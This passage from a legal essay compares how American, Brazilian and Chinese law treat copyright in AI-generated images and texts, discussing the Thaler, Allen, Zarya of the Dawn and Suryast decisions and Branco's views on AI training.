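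A musical example from Branco's thesis supports the same conclusion. Vicente Celestino wrote the song "O Ébrio" in 1936 and died in 1968, and a film of the same name used the song in 1946. Branco calculated that the film would enter the public domain in 2017 but the song only in 2039. In the meantime, he argued, people could use the song as part of the film but could not extract it for other purposes. By analogy, a protected passage stays protected when it appears in an otherwise free output.

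The rule would not help an illustrator who loses commissions to a system trained on her drawings if the system's pictures copy none of them. Branco addressed this problem separately, telling the deputies that the law should discourage "expressive" uses that substitute for existing works. He distinguished these from technical uses of data such as medical or climate records, which rarely produce such substitutes. Article 63 of the AI bill exempts text and data mining only if it has no commercial purpose. Branco suggested changing this condition, saying it might matter more that the mining does not compete with the normal exploitation of the work.

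That test could cover some systems whose output never copies a sentence or an image. It would be hard to apply, since a developer may not know during training which markets its system will affect. Branco doubted that copyright could solve the whole problem. He described the displacement of authors, which he raised again in August 2026, as partly a labour-market issue. A displaced illustrator may have no infringement claim, so she would have to rely on payment for training or on measures outside copyright.

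## American decisions on AI works compared with Brazilian law

No Brazilian court is known to have decided who, if anyone, owns a picture that an AI system made. The United States has several such decisions, most of them by the US Copyright Office, which registers copyright claims. They do not bind Brazilian judges, but they deal with real works much like Helena's pictures, and a Brazilian court would probably hear the same arguments from both sides.

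### Stephen Thaler's machine

In November 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed the author as the Creativity Machine, an AI system he had built, and said it had made the picture autonomously. He claimed the copyright for himself by calling the picture a work made for hire, a category in which American law treats an employer as the author. The Copyright Office refused, and Thaler sued. According to The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works* (2026), Judge Beryl Howell ruled against him in August 2023 because American copyright "protects only works of human creation".

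Thaler appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the refusal on 18 March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, an opinion written by Millett (2025). The American statute does not define "author", so the court inferred the meaning from other provisions. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, certain rights pass to a widow, widower or children, and an application must give the author's nationality. These rules make sense only if authors are human. A Brazilian judge could reason the same way, since Brazil's Copyright Law also counts seventy years from the author's death. The judge would not need to, however, because article 11 expressly requires a natural person.

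The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 and gave no reasons (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The appeals court's ruling therefore stands, but the Supreme Court has not endorsed it.

The ruling is fairly narrow. Thaler had told the Office that no human contributed to the picture. CALI's *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a law textbook chapter, recounts that during the appeal he claimed instead to have controlled the machine. The judges refused to consider this because he had not raised it with the Office. They therefore decided that a machine cannot be an author, which is already clear in Brazil, and left open whether a person who writes prompts can be one.

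### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won the Colorado State Fair's fine art competition in 2022, raises that question. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in the lawsuit that followed, describes how he made it. He entered prompts at least 624 times in Midjourney, an image generator that returned four pictures each time. He chose one, had Midjourney produce four variations of it, and picked his favorite. He then enlarged it, corrected details in Photoshop, and enlarged it again with another AI program.

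Allen applied for registration in September 2022 as the sole author and did not mention AI. The Office knew from the press that he had used it and asked for his prompts. He described them only in general terms, comparing their disclosure to explaining a magic trick. The examiner accepted that his own edits had added creative authorship and offered to consider a registration limited to them. Allen wanted to register the whole picture, but the Office refused and made its refusal final in September 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Artist Sues for Copyright Protection After Using 624 AI Prompts* (2024) reported his lawsuit a year later.

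Allen relies on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, the 1884 case in which the Supreme Court held that copyright could protect a photograph even though a machine had made the image. He also argues that chance has never barred protection and that his picture is plainly original. In a motion quoted in IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), he argued that nobody could call the picture "garden variety" because it had won a state art competition.

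The prize is irrelevant because the Office denied only that the picture's originality was Allen's. The photographer in *Sarony* had posed his sitter, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light. The Office compares Allen instead to a collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. It cites a case in which a builder gave a contractor a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings, but was not their author. In another case, by contrast, a man who had a printer combine several maps could be the author of the result, because he had directed the work in detail and the printer only had to transcribe it.

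Midjourney clearly did more than transcribe. In one of the Office's examples, the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green pitchers with different shapes, shades and eyes. Midjourney warned in its instructions that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. The Office concedes that randomness alone does not defeat a claim, but treats it as evidence that the user did not determine the expression. This reasoning is convincing in Allen's case, partly because he withheld his prompts, so nobody can check which features of the picture he asked for.

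It is less convincing for newer generators. The Office notes that nothing shows Allen's first 623 prompts had any effect on the 624th. He could only accept a whole picture or try again. In a footnote, the Office sets aside models released from early 2025 that can edit an existing picture on instruction. If Helena tells such a model to move only the moon, she changes one feature at a time and keeps those she has already chosen. She still has not drawn the moon, but her claim to have created the composition is much stronger than Allen's.

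Both sides have asked the court to decide the case without a trial. The latest report listed on Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* page dates from January 2026, and no judgment appears to have followed by December. A judgment might not settle the matter, because the court is reviewing whether the Office acted lawfully and reasonably, and it could rule for the Office just because Allen refused to exclude the AI-generated material from his claim. Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* describes the protection of AI works as unsettled, partly because applicants can challenge the Office's final refusals in federal court, as Allen has done.

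In August, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* on another legal fight, over Tung Tung Sahur, an internet character that resembles a cartoon stick and was created with seven prompts. On the Office's reasoning, the difference between seven prompts and 624 does not matter in itself, because American copyright does not reward effort. The Brazilian statute does not either, so Helena would have to show what her sixty prompts determined, not how long they took.

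### The Copyright Office's report on prompts

The U.S. Copyright Office set out its general position on 29 January 2025 in the second part of its study *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. The Office reports that it received more than 10,000 comments, about half of them on whether AI works can have copyright. It concluded that copyright protects what a human author expresses in a work, even if the work also contains AI-generated material, but does not cover purely AI-generated material or material where a person had too little control over the expression. The Office decides each case on its facts.

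The US Copyright Office also concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control. Barry Sookman's *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (2025) quotes the Office's main reason, that prompts "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectible ideas". The Office illustrated this with a generated picture of a cat in a robe. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report* lists features that the prompt did not specify, including the cat's breed, colouring and pose, and a human hand that did not belong in the picture.

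The Office also did not think that repeated prompting changed the result. According to the technology news site The Decoder, it compared this to rolling dice repeatedly without controlling how they land. The comparison works for a user who keeps entering the same prompt. Rewriting the prompt is more like loading the dice, since each change makes some pictures more likely than others. This gives the user some control, though perhaps not enough to make them an author.

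A Brazilian judge could adopt most of this reasoning, because article 8 also excludes ideas from protection. But the conclusion on prompts depends on what generators could do in January 2025.

The report gives more weight to material that users supply. If an artist uploads her own drawing and it remains visible in the output, she keeps her copyright in what she drew. The Office had been stricter in December 2023, when it refused to register *Suryast*. Ankit Sahni had given an AI painting app one of his photographs, Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as a model for the style, and a setting for how strongly to apply that style. The Office found that the app had determined how to combine the two images, and said it could not separate Sahni's contribution from the result.

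In Brazil, Sahni would have rights in the original photograph because article 7 covers photographs, and article 29 would require others to get permission to adapt it. He could probably stop a company from printing the output if his photograph was recognisable in it, even if he had no rights in the imitation of Van Gogh's brushwork.

The Office saw no need for new legislation, whereas Schirru and Ferro each proposed a special right for AI output in Brazil.

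### *Zarya of the Dawn* under Brazilian law

The comic *Zarya of the Dawn* is the most useful American case for comparison because it combines human and machine contributions. Kristina Kashtanova wrote the text and made the images with Midjourney. *Copyright Registration for AI-Generated Works* (Center for Art Law, 2023) reports that Kashtanova described using many prompts over repeated attempts, then editing some of the results. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the whole comic in September 2022, but later learned from Kashtanova's public statements that an AI program had made the images.

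In a letter of 21 February 2023, the Office said it would cancel the certificate and issue a narrower one. The new certificate, as quoted in Knowing Machines' *Registration of "Zarya of the Dawn"*, covers the text and the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the text and the AI artwork, but not the images themselves.

Branco is not known to have commented on this decision, the other American cases or the Office's report, and his slides for the deputies on 10 September 2025 do not mention them. His 2011 thesis used the American rule that authors must be human, but only to discuss translation software. At the 2025 hearing he used foreign law mainly to argue about training, citing article 5(2) of the Berne Convention. That article also matters for output, although he did not apply it that way. If Kashtanova sued a publisher over copies sold in Brazil, the judge would decide the extent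 of protection under Brazil's Copyright Law, whatever the American certificate covered. The result that follows is therefore an inference from that law, not Branco's opinion.

The text is clearly protected because it is a literary work by a natural person, and protection began when Kashtanova wrote it down. A publisher would need permission to reprint or translate it and would have to name Kashtanova as its author.

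Kashtanova would probably also have rights in the selection and arrangement, under the rule on collections in article 7. In a comic, these rights could cover the choice and order of the images and how each page combines them with the words. A publisher that copied whole pages would infringe these rights, but one that used a few images to tell a different story probably would not.

The American registration of Elisa Shupe's novel *AI Machinations* shows how little such a right can cover. Shupe generated the text with ChatGPT, and her lawyer said she then changed almost every line. According to The Fashion Law, the Copyright Office registered only her selection, coordination and arrangement of the text in April 2024, so she probably could not stop someone from publishing the sentences in a different order. A Brazilian court might give her more protection, because she could use Branco's argument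 about revised machine translations to claim the lines she rewrote.

The images in *Zarya* are harder to decide. A Brazilian judge could accept the Office's reasoning and find that nobody holds rights in them, or could examine them one by one. An image that Kashtanova accepted after a short prompt would probably have no author. For an image made through many revisions, Kashtanova could claim the composition, as Helena could with her second picture, and edits by hand could be protected separately. A Brazilian court would therefore probably reach the same result as the American decision on the text and the arrangement, but could differ on some of the images.

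### Registration and disputes

Copyright begins automatically in both countries, but American authors have a stronger reason to register. The owner of an American work generally cannot sue for infringement until the U.S. Copyright Office has registered the work or refused to. If a work contains more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material, the applicant must exclude that material from the copyright claim. The Office told the court in January 2026 that it had registered thousands of works created using AI, and that Allen could probably have had a certificate if he had excluded the AI-generated material.

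An American copyright certificate creates a presumption that the copyright is valid and that the facts stated in the certificate are true. In Brazil, under article 13, the person named on a work is presumed to be its author, without any examination. If *Zarya* appeared in São Paulo with only Kashtanova's name on the cover, a publisher that wanted to use the images freely would have to prove that Midjourney had determined their expression. In the United States, the publisher could begin by pointing out that the certificate does not cover the images.

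The US Copyright Office does not detect AI very reliably, though. Neither Kashtanova nor Allen disclosed using it when they applied, and the Office found out only because their works had attracted publicity. An unknown illustrator who didn't disclose it might well have obtained a full certificate. The exclusions can also be very brief, so a certificate may not show exactly which parts of a picture a human made, and a court would still have to work that out.

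Brazil could ask authors to make similar exclusions when they register, but this would achieve little while registration is optional. The rule would instead have to apply to evidence in lawsuits, for example by requiring claimants to disclose how they used AI. Helena could not then rely on the presumption if she kept her prompts secret, as Allen did.

### A Chinese ruling for the user

A Chinese court has been more generous to a user than the U.S. Copyright Office has. A man surnamed Li made a picture with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and a person surnamed Liu published it online without permission. The Fashion Law reports that in November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that the picture qualified for copyright and that Liu had infringed it. Andres Guadamuz, a professor of intellectual property law at the University of Sussex, cautions that other Chinese courts can easily reverse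 or ignore the Beijing court's rulings on the subject.

Helena could cite the ruling to support her second picture, though a Brazilian judge could disregard it. To reach the same result, the judge would have to find that she had created the picture through her prompts, which article 11 does not rule out. The British rule on computer-generated works would be much harder to follow in Brazil, because Congress would first have to change the statute.
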